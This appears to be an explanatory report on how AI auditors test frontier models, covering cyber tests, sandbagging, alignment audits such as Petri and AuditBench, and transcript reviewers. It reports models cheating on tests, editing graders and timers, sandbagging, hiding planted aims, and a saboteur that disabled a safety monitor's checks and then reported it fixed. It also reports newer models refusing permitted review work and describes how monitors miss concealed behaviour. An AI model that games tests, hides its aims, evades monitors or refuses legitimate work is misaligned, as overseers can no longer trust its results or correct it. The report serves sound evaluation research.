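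The simulation also left out much of what protects a real company. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and AISI had turned off some Windows defences for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

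Good tests are now scarcer than test runs. AISI also has a set of shorter cyber tasks, the longest of which would take an expert up to 12 hours. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. When a model gets everything right, the test can't show how much more the model could do, and writing a harder test may take experts months.

### How to count a success by cheating

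A model can also reach the goal by breaking the rules of the test. All five models in one AISI study did this in some of their runs without being asked. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the systems running the test.

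AISI found these cases by having a language model read the transcripts, after checking the model against examples of cheating that people had identified. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases. CyberScoop reports that manual review and AI monitoring together can detect cheating for now, but AISI warns that future models may hide it better.

When testers find cheating, they have to decide how to count it, and their choice can change the verdict. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three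 ways.

| Cheating attempts counted as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a law restricted any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be unrestricted under METR's usual method but restricted under either of the other two methods, even though the model and its answers would be the same.

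Each method relies on an assumption that could be wrong. If METR counts cheating as failure, it assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but the model may only have found cheating easier. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for problems it avoided. Leaving the attempts out could bias the results, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

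METR didn't consider any of the three time horizons robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. An AI auditor could have calculated all three time horizons in minutes, but it could not have settled which one the law should use. Whoever writes the law should choose before seeing the results. The right choice also depends on the danger in question, because a model that steals the answer to a programming task has shown some skill at hacking without showing that it can program.

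### What a person can do in a laboratory

A common fear in biology is that a model will help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Written tests make this look plausible. AISI reports that models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A judge model could mark such answers, but the answers don't show whether a beginner could follow the advice in a laboratory.

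In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

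The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped people finish, but the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

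The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. AI probably helped somewhat, although the researchers chose the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

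An auditor could not have obtained the main result by reading text, because the evidence was in physical samples. Laboratory staff, who did not know which group each sample came from, counted living cells, checked DNA sequences and measured how much virus participants had produced. The chat logs recorded the models' advice but not whether a participant contaminated the cells while following it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, possibly because a video can show how to handle the equipment.

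The comparison group was just as important. An auditor that read only the chats of the four people who succeeded with AI might have concluded that AI had taught four beginners to do the work, because those chats wouldn't have shown that five others succeeded without AI.

AI could still take over parts of such a trial, such as checking the models' advice for errors, which were frequent when the models had to recommend DNA sequences. Some biological risks also involve work done entirely on a computer. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information, and software can check much of the agents' work. But a laboratory trial takes months, and models change faster. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, so it provides little evidence of what a beginner could do with the models of late 2026.

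### Auditors that refuse to play the attacker

Testing whether an AI agent would help a criminal requires someone to act as the criminal. If the auditor is a language model trained to be harmless, it may refuse that role. The target model then never faces a serious attempt, so the test makes it look safer than it is.

Song and Qi trained an auditor to act as a persistent malicious user who adapts whenever the target model refuses. In one experiment with this auditor, the target model completed the harmful task in all 10 cases. When they replaced the auditor with the version from before this training, that version refused to write a harmful plan in all 10 cases.

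They also compared their auditor with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which an auditor model invents situations and then questions the target model. They scored the results from 0 to 100 by how often the target model complied and how serious the harm could be. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.1 with their auditor and no more than 13 with Petri, even after they gave Petri their own tasks and a stronger model. The same target model had refused every request when they asked it directly, so a regulator who saw only that result would have thought it very safe.

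The comparison is a little unfair to Petri, which tests for subtler misbehaviour such as deception. The score of 82.1 is also a poor guide to real harm. It comes from only 30 tasks, a language model made up the results of the target model's actions, and other language models judged how much damage those actions could do. The judges also wrongly marked two runs by another model as refusals. When the researchers read those runs, they found that the model had done the harmful work and described it as a safety measure.

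Even so, a gap this large shows that a safety score can depend as much on the auditor as on the target model. An auditor should therefore report its refusals separately, so that nobody counts a test it refused to run as one the target model passed. An inspectorate would also need at least one auditor that will behave badly when a test requires it, and would have to guard that auditor carefully. Song and Qi acknowledge that criminals could use the same methods to get around safeguards.

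### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

If a model breaks into a simulated network, testers can read the transcript to see how it did so and check that it didn't cheat. They can also repeat the attack if they have doubts. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have had too small a budget, poor instructions or an auditor that gave up too early.

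The model may also have failed by chance. A model that succeeds once in every ten attempts has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. An attacker who made 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Findings that a model cannot do a task also go out of date. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but the version AISI tested a month later under the same name solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

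The most worrying possibility is that the model failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose half of the models under test are dangerous, a dangerous model passes the test 90% of the time, and a harmless one passes 5% of the time through cheating or scoring errors. A model that fails then has about a 10% chance of being dangerous. If sandbagging lowers the pass rate of dangerous models to 50%, that chance rises to 34%. For a model that passes, the chance of being dangerous falls only from 95% to 91%.

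To sandbag only during tests, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. Recent models show signs of this ability, called evaluation awareness. In April 2026, AISI placed an agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide from it where it was running. The agent identified AISI, worked out who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

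In August, the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that with employees of AI companies, the models tended to be more cautious and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer ones.

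These results show that models can pick up on who is testing them and that their written reasoning may not reveal this, but none shows that a model deliberately lowered its score on a dangerous-capability test. Researchers are working on ways to detect sandbagging, including from transcripts, and AISI has compared ten methods in a game where one team tries to catch another team's sandbagging models. METR sees a similar problem with bad behaviour in general. It could become more worried if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

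How easily an AI auditor can supply the evidence for a rule therefore depends on the rule's wording. If the rule restricts models that pass a dangerous-capability test, the auditor can supply the evidence easily, at least in cyber. If developers must show that a model lacks the capability, the evidence is a low score, and the auditor also has to show that it tried hard enough to find the capability. OpenAI faced this problem before releasing GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said its tests and expert assessments meant it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, but it did not claim to have proved that the model was dangerous.

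## Questioning a model to find hidden aims

A capability test shows what a model can do when asked. A government might also want rules about what models do unasked, such as a ban on models that quietly favour a foreign power or sabotage safety research at the company that built them. Checking such a rule means searching for a tendency that may appear in one conversation out of a thousand and that the model may deny having. Researchers call this search an alignment audit, and AI agents can now do much of it.

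### How an auditing agent works

The agent starts with a target model and some tools. The most basic tool is a chat window, where the agent writes the user's messages and can also write the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. The agent guesses what might be wrong with the target, invents a situation that would reveal the fault, talks to the target and examines the replies. Then it revises its guess and tries again.

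Anthropic described three such agents in July 2025, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. In one example, an agent used a tool that reads the target's internal activity. The agent guessed from the readings that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this. Anthropic later released two open-source tools, Petri and Bloom. Song and Qi compared Petri with their own auditor.

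| Auditor | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | A target model, plus tools for chatting with it, searching its training data and reading its internal activity | A report on the target's hidden aim |
| Evaluation agent | A description of one behaviour | A test of how often a model shows that behaviour |
| Red-teaming agent | A list of ideas for provoking bad behaviour | Hundreds of conversations, with the most worrying picked out |
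| Petri | Scenarios that people have outlined in a few sentences | Transcripts with scores and summaries |
| Bloom | A description of one behaviour, with examples if available | The share of conversations in which the behaviour appeared, and a report |

One scenario in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) has the auditor pose as a partner in a wealth-management firm. The auditor leaves a file where the target will find it, showing that the target will be told the next day to push risky investments on every client. The auditor makes up the firm, the client files and the results of any commands the target runs. If an approach isn't working, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model then quotes the important passages before scoring the transcript on 36 qualities, such as whether the target deceived the user. Anthropic found that a judge invented far fewer details when it had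 to quote first.

People still supply the ideas, because Anthropic found that 2025 models were not very good at inventing strategies from scratch. The auditor can also prompt the behaviour it is looking for. In a test of whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, it sometimes asked the target whether any authorities should know, and in those cases the test measured whether the target would act on a suggestion.

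Petri is meant for exploring, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how common a known behaviour is. One agent works out what the behaviour would look like, another writes scenarios, a third plays them out with the target, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Bloom reports the share of conversations that scored 7 or more. To check the judges, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand. The scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

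The result also depends on which model runs the scenarios. One target had instructions to become peppier as a conversation went on. With most models running the conversation, it scored about six points higher than a normal model, but with GPT-5 it scored only one point higher. Someone using only GPT-5 would have concluded that there was hardly anything to find.

### Planting faults to score the auditor

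Researchers plant behaviours in a model so that they know what these audits should find. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) tested human auditors this way. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams of researchers, who didn't know the aim, to investigate the model. Three of the teams found the aim.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh hundreds of times. Researchers can therefore measure the agent's success rate and how it changes with different tools.

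Anthropic's investigator agent found the hidden aim in the same model 13% of the time. Boyer (2025), in reading-group notes that share the paper's title, explains that the model had 53 biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, all of which came from false documents in its training data. To succeed, the agent had to find this common cause. Each attempt took three to eight hours. The agent tended to stick to its first idea, so Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and gave the findings to another agent, which succeeded 42% of the time.

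That gain is large but could have been larger. Boyer says the pooling agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. If each had a 13% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right about 75% of the time, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75. The pooling agent therefore probably had a correct report in many of the cases it got wrong, and running more investigations only helps if somebody can recognise the correct one.

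Anthropic tested its other two agents on ten models instructed to behave oddly. The evaluation agent's tests told these models apart from normal ones in 88% of runs. The red-teaming agent found seven of the ten behaviours. According to Boyer, this agent held two conversations for each of 255 ideas and kept the 60 most worrying, and a person still had to read its output.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the evaluation agent had trouble with self-promotion, deliberately poor research and "hardcoding" (writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem), and that the red-teaming agent had similar trouble. Deliberately poor research and hardcoding are among the more dangerous of the ten behaviours because they would let a model undermine work that people rely on.

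The trouble with self-promotion may not have been the auditor's fault. When Gupta and colleagues tried Bloom on the same ten behaviours, it separated nine of the altered models from normal ones and failed on self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the normal model, which was supposed to lack this behaviour, promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

### What AuditBench found

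Testing an auditor on one model with one hidden aim can't show how well it would do on other models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with planted behaviours for *AuditBench*. They made one model for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model to conceal them. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

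All the main results come from versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that played a fictitious model called PRISM-4. Half of them learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an AI displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

At this point many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers collected these admissions, rewrote them to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half of the models they used a stronger method that also penalised the original admissions.

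The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it named ten behaviours the target might have, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any of the ten was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue a piece of raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
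| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reading 50 Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools made the target do something other than answer questions as an assistant. One target flattered Anthropic's staff but didn't reveal this in ordinary chat. When it had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the target treated people from different companies, and found the flattery in 29 of 32 runs on the models with weaker concealment.

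The target's training mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents, with weaker concealment training, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations, with stronger concealment training. With the best tool, it succeeded 87% of the time in the easiest group. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the agent's success rate.

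Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group. Against the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

### Good tools in the hands of a poor investigator

Several tools produced useful evidence that the agent then failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue raw text, it never did. When it could choose the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have said anyway. A helper model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time fixed much of this, so the same tools worked much better with it.

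Other tools misled the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas from the summaries. It became much better at spotting a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at spotting one that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). The honesty tool often made targets confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

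Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but failed to interpret it. In one case, a tool reported that a target that hardcoded its answers had internal activity related to the format of programming-contest problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check whether the target was cheating on tests. These success rates are for a small model from 2025, and a more capable auditor would probably do better.

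The scoring was generous, however. An agent that names ten behaviours and gets one right may be wrong about the other nine. Since every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### Training a model to admit its aims

Another approach is to make the target more honest and then ask it about its aims. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it truthfully said whether its answer was correct when asked. None of the exchanges mentioned hidden aims.

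The researchers then gave the model tasks and instructed it to keep part of each one secret. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors and choose only American Airlines, even when that cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip and sent the user's location to an outside address.

Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked the model directly whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, and made a false admission in no more than 1% of the cases where it had none. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. When the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use, it revealed the same share of details in three of the four tasks.

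These results are far better than any auditing agent achieved on AuditBench, but the problem was easier. The secret was always in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it had just read. A model might not be able to state an aim it picked up over months of training. It is somewhat encouraging that many of AuditBench's models could describe their trained-in behaviour until the researchers taught them to hide it, but Li and colleagues didn't test their method on models like those.

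The result also looks more useful than it would be in practice because half of the test cases contained a secret. If only 1% of models had a hidden aim, and the method caught 97% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%, about half of the admissions would be false.

An inspector would also need permission to retrain a copy of the target, which a company might refuse. The training doesn't make the model safer, either. The retrained GPT-4.1 completed its secret tasks as often as before, and was no easier for a monitoring model to catch doing them.

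### What the audits of 2026 found

Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model, and Anthropic's cards now include the results of an automated audit. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company has used the test tool Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in May 2026.

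According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the audit consists of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. A judge scores the target on roughly 30 qualities. Besides the audit, Anthropic's June 2026 card covers reports from pilot users, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, and a review of its training data.

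In July, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, based on this audit. Quartz (2026) reports that it gave fewer deceptive answers than earlier Claude models and was harder to manipulate. Anthropic says Petri scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they depend on which scenarios the researchers include. A model with the best score so far could still be too dangerous to release.

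The scores may also make a model look safer than it is if it recognises the test. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model cooperated somewhat more with misuse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of evaluation awareness.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to make the test harder to recognise. A second model reads each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that look unrealistic to be rewritten. Together with better scenarios, this roughly halved the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test. But the more realistic scenarios also hid the chance to misbehave among routine material, and some targets never noticed it. These targets get the same good score as targets that noticed the chance and turned it down.

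The most direct check on these audits was a blind test at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless versions. The auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. Bowman, who has the same role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

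He got all five right. One transcript showed him a model that was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, switched off the monitor's checks for deception, and then reported that it was fixed. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The agent's report identified only one of the three. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, and nearly always recorded it in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost it when summarising thousands of transcripts and averaging their scores. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, which looks the same as a harmless model's. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A rule requiring developers to hand over their worst transcripts would therefore be more useful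 than one requiring an average.

The harmless models in this test also misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have caught all three saboteurs on its own if it had compared them with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Governments care about faults that nobody planted, and there are good reasons to doubt that auditors find these as reliably as planted ones. Researchers plant a behaviour by giving the model brief extra training on a single theme. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of the model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. A planted behaviour can also be described in a sentence, which lets a judge tell whether the auditor found it, but nobody knows whether a natural aim could be described so simply.

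The people who build an auditor may also be too familiar with the test. Anthropic warns that its investigator agent's results may be unrepresentative because it developed and scored the agent on the same hidden-aim game.

AuditBench strengthens the objection. The same 14 behaviours were more than twice as hard to find in one group of models as in another, only because the researchers had trained them differently. If success depends this much on how researchers plant a fault, there's little basis for predicting the success rate for a fault that nobody planted.

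Defenders can reply that auditors have already found faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent noticed that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into a state that researchers named "spiritual bliss". Petri found that models would try to report a company for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. In the blind test, the agent caught one of the supposedly harmless models giving a false report while acting as a monitor.

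This reply shows that auditors can find natural faults, but not what share they find. The little evidence on that share is discouraging. Boyer notes that when Anthropic tried its investigator agent on real models, the agent found harmful content but missed subtler problems such as blackmail.

Tests with planted faults are still the best way to compare two auditors, or to reject one that misses obvious cases. They work less well for estimating how many real faults an auditor will catch. A developer could get a better estimate by recording every serious fault discovered after a model's release and checking whether the audit had flagged it. That record would consist of real faults, though it would leave out any that nobody discovers.

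### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an auditor that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the auditor detects 87% of hidden aims, as the best tool did in AuditBench's easiest group, the chance falls to 1.4%. If it detects 22%, the average for the hardest group, the chance falls only to 8%. A verifier who doesn't know which group a model resembles can't tell how much the audit has reduced the chance of a hidden aim.

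The length of the questioning also matters. *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model still kept a secret in about 15% of cases after 100 turns of questioning by an investigator. If the chance of a slip were the same on every turn, a 15-turn conversation, the limit that Sheshadri and colleagues set for Petri, would have revealed the secret only about a quarter of the time. An auditor that finds nothing should therefore report how long it questioned the model, which situations it tried and how often it finds planted faults of the same kind.

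A clean result is most convincing for a model that would misbehave openly, provided a person has read the worst transcripts. Anthropic's blind test supports only this limited conclusion, because its saboteurs were not trained to hide from an audit. Treutlein and colleagues leave saboteurs that conceal their aims or recognise the test to future work.

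## Reading the records of what AI agents did

An auditor that questions a model has to invent situations, and the model may realize they are invented. The auditor can instead read transcripts of work the model has already done, which sometimes reveals faults that questioning misses. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes an Anthropic model, Hacker-Opus, that cheated on its training tasks. Standard alignment audits gave it about the same scores as the version from before this training. But when Anthropic ran its routine monitors over the training records, they flagged 97% of the training environments in which the model cheated at least 1% of the time. The cheating was easier to detect because the model stated it openly in its written reasoning.

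Companies may run agents millions of times, and in most of those runs the agent does nothing wrong. The usefulness of an AI reviewer (an AI auditor that only reads transcripts) therefore depends heavily on how many false alarms it raises.

### From a transcript to a score

METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, came with a simple reviewer that shows how the method works. Software cuts each transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages in every chunk to give the reviewer the agent's task. The reviewer gives a suspicion score from 0 to 10, with a reason.

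Whoever runs the reviewer chooses a threshold and flags every transcript whose score reaches it. Suppose 100 transcripts contain violations and 1,000 do not. A threshold of 8 might catch 60 of the violations and wrongly flag 10 other transcripts. Lowering it to 4 might catch 85 violations with 50 false positives, and lowering it to 1 might catch 97 with 300 false positives. The reviewer is equally skilled in all three cases, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

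In practice there may be few thresholds to choose from, because METR found that models rarely gave scores between the two extremes. No useful threshold will catch a violation that scores 0.

Long transcripts add another difficulty, which is how to combine the scores of their chunks. If a transcript is given the highest score of any of its chunks, each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. A reviewer that wrongly flags one in 200 innocent chunks would flag almost 10% of innocent transcripts that have 20 chunks.

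### METR's labelled transcripts

METR built the MALT dataset because it already used AI reviewers in its evaluations but had no verified labels to test them against. The dataset's transcripts come from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Staff and contractors checked 2,690 transcripts by hand and found nothing suspicious in 1,014. The other 1,676 contained suspicious behaviour, but in 1,505 of these METR had told the model to misbehave.

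The most common natural fault was reward hacking, scoring well on a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. METR found 103 cases by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having a model classify some transcripts. A person then reviewed each case. In one, an agent told to speed up a training script handed in the original model without training it.

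METR found no severe cases of natural sandbagging, so it created artificial ones by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, for example by making subtle mistakes or imitating a weaker model. Claude often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model rewrite those passages, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task", for instance.

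METR then tested several OpenAI and Anthropic models as reviewers. It used a false-positive rate of 5%, which would produce about as many false alarms as its staff could check during an evaluation. The best reviewers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The test had only about 100 examples of reward hacking, so the true detection rate for it could be between about 80% and 92%.

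When METR hid the agent's written reasoning, reviewers detected reward hacking about as well, since it usually shows up in the code. Sandbagging became harder to detect, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. METR also rewrote the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages, and the reviewers did about as well as they had with the original.

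The detection rates probably overstate the reviewers' ability. Cheating that produces a normal score and contains none of the keywords was less likely to get into the dataset, and the sandbagging examples are often obvious. METR says that nobody should rely on transcript review to catch real sandbagging, which might look no different from the work of a weaker model.

Reviewers can also miss blatant cases. One agent, asked to make a program faster, changed the clock so that the scorer measured only a thousandth of the time that had passed, and explained the trick in a code comment. The reviewer, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had used valid optimisations without manipulating any timers.

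### Newer models as reviewers

A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They barely changed METR's instructions to the reviewer. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best reviewers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

All of the reviewers caught OpenAI's o3 model cheating in a programming contest. The model had noticed that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and it edited the library so that every answer would pass. In its reasoning, the model explained exactly what the edit would do.

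It isn't clear that newer models did better than older ones. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, from OpenTools, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, but GPT-5 was also the best reviewer in METR's own test, where the top detection rate was 87%. The test OpenTools describes may have contained easier cases, because METR published only 7,179 of its transcripts and withheld those from non-public tasks. For sandbagging, OpenTools gives a range of 71% to 81%, which is hardly an improvement on METR's 78%, possibly because some transcripts don't contain the evidence that even a better reviewer would need.

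Two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that the models would have reviewed them if given different instructions. In another test of AI investigators, *How good are slop vestigators*, Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request, and Opus 5 handed over to the older Opus 4.8 partway through five of its six runs. A verifier would need to know about such a switch, because error rates measured for one model may not hold for its replacement.

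Hall and Thompson also studied a second dataset, of risky actions that agents took for users in real life. They conclude that using AI reviewers to catch nearly every violation isn't feasible, because it produces too many false alarms. But they consider the reviewers extremely useful for estimating how common a violation is. The first conclusion is easy to confirm with arithmetic, but the second is only partly right.

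### One million transcripts

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, and 1,000 of them contain a violation. A reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 800 of the runs with violations, along with 49,950 runs that contain none. Only 1.6% of the flags are correct. If a person needs ten minutes for each flagged transcript, checking them all takes about 8,500 hours, more than four years of full-time work, and still doesn't find the 200 violations that the reviewer missed.

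For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%. METR's dataset is too small to show that a reviewer has reached that rate. Even if a reviewer flagged none of the 1,014 transcripts that people judged innocent, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%. METR presumes that another 8,229 transcripts are innocent, but it expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong.

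A second reviewer could check the first one's flags. If it kept 90% of the real violations and only 5% of the false alarms, 720 violations and about 2,500 false alarms would remain, and 22% of the flags would be correct. This assumes that the two reviewers don't tend to wrongly flag the same innocent transcripts, which is optimistic if both are language models with similar training.

Judging runs in groups also helps, as Anthropic's monitors did with Hacker-Opus. Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs of one task and cheat in 1% of them. The reviewer would flag about 575 runs, compared with about 500 if none had cheated. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 45, so this task would stand out even though most of the individual flags are wrong. The company could then inspect the task for a loophole. A single violation among the 10,000 runs would not visibly change the total.

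Real base rates vary widely between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety test that gives models opportunities to take shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating, and Grok had 78%. The same reviewer as before would be correct in about two-thirds of its flags on Claude's runs and 98% of its flags on Grok's.

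At the other extreme, The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. The same reviewer would probably catch four or five of the six but also raise about 7,000 false alarms. For violations like these, it would be sensible to start with other evidence, such as network records, which a simple program could check to discard every run that never contacted an outside machine.

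### Estimating how common a violation is

To estimate how common a violation is, nobody needs to know which flags are correct. If *p* is the share of runs that contain a violation, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of runs that the reviewer flags is

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example with a million runs, the reviewer flags 5.075% of them. With the true values, *s* = 80% and *f* = 5%, the formula correctly returns 0.1%. But if the company believes *f* is 4.5%, the formula returns 0.76%, more than seven times the true rate. If the company believes *f* is 5.5%, the formula returns a negative number.

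The table repeats the calculation for violations that are more common. The true false-positive rate is 5% throughout.

| True share of runs with a violation | Estimate if the company assumes 4.5% | Estimate if the company assumes 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.76% | −0.57% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 29.5% |

An error of half a percentage point in *f* hardly matters when 10% or 30% of runs contain a violation, so Hall and Thompson's claim holds for common violations. When violations are rare, the same error is larger than the quantity the company wants to measure.

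Reviewing more runs doesn't fix this, because the error comes from *f*. Fixing it would require measuring *f* on more transcripts that are known to be innocent. With METR's 1,014 transcripts, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 0.05 points would take around 730,000 transcripts. People would have to check all of them by hand, and they could count the violations directly with that much checking.

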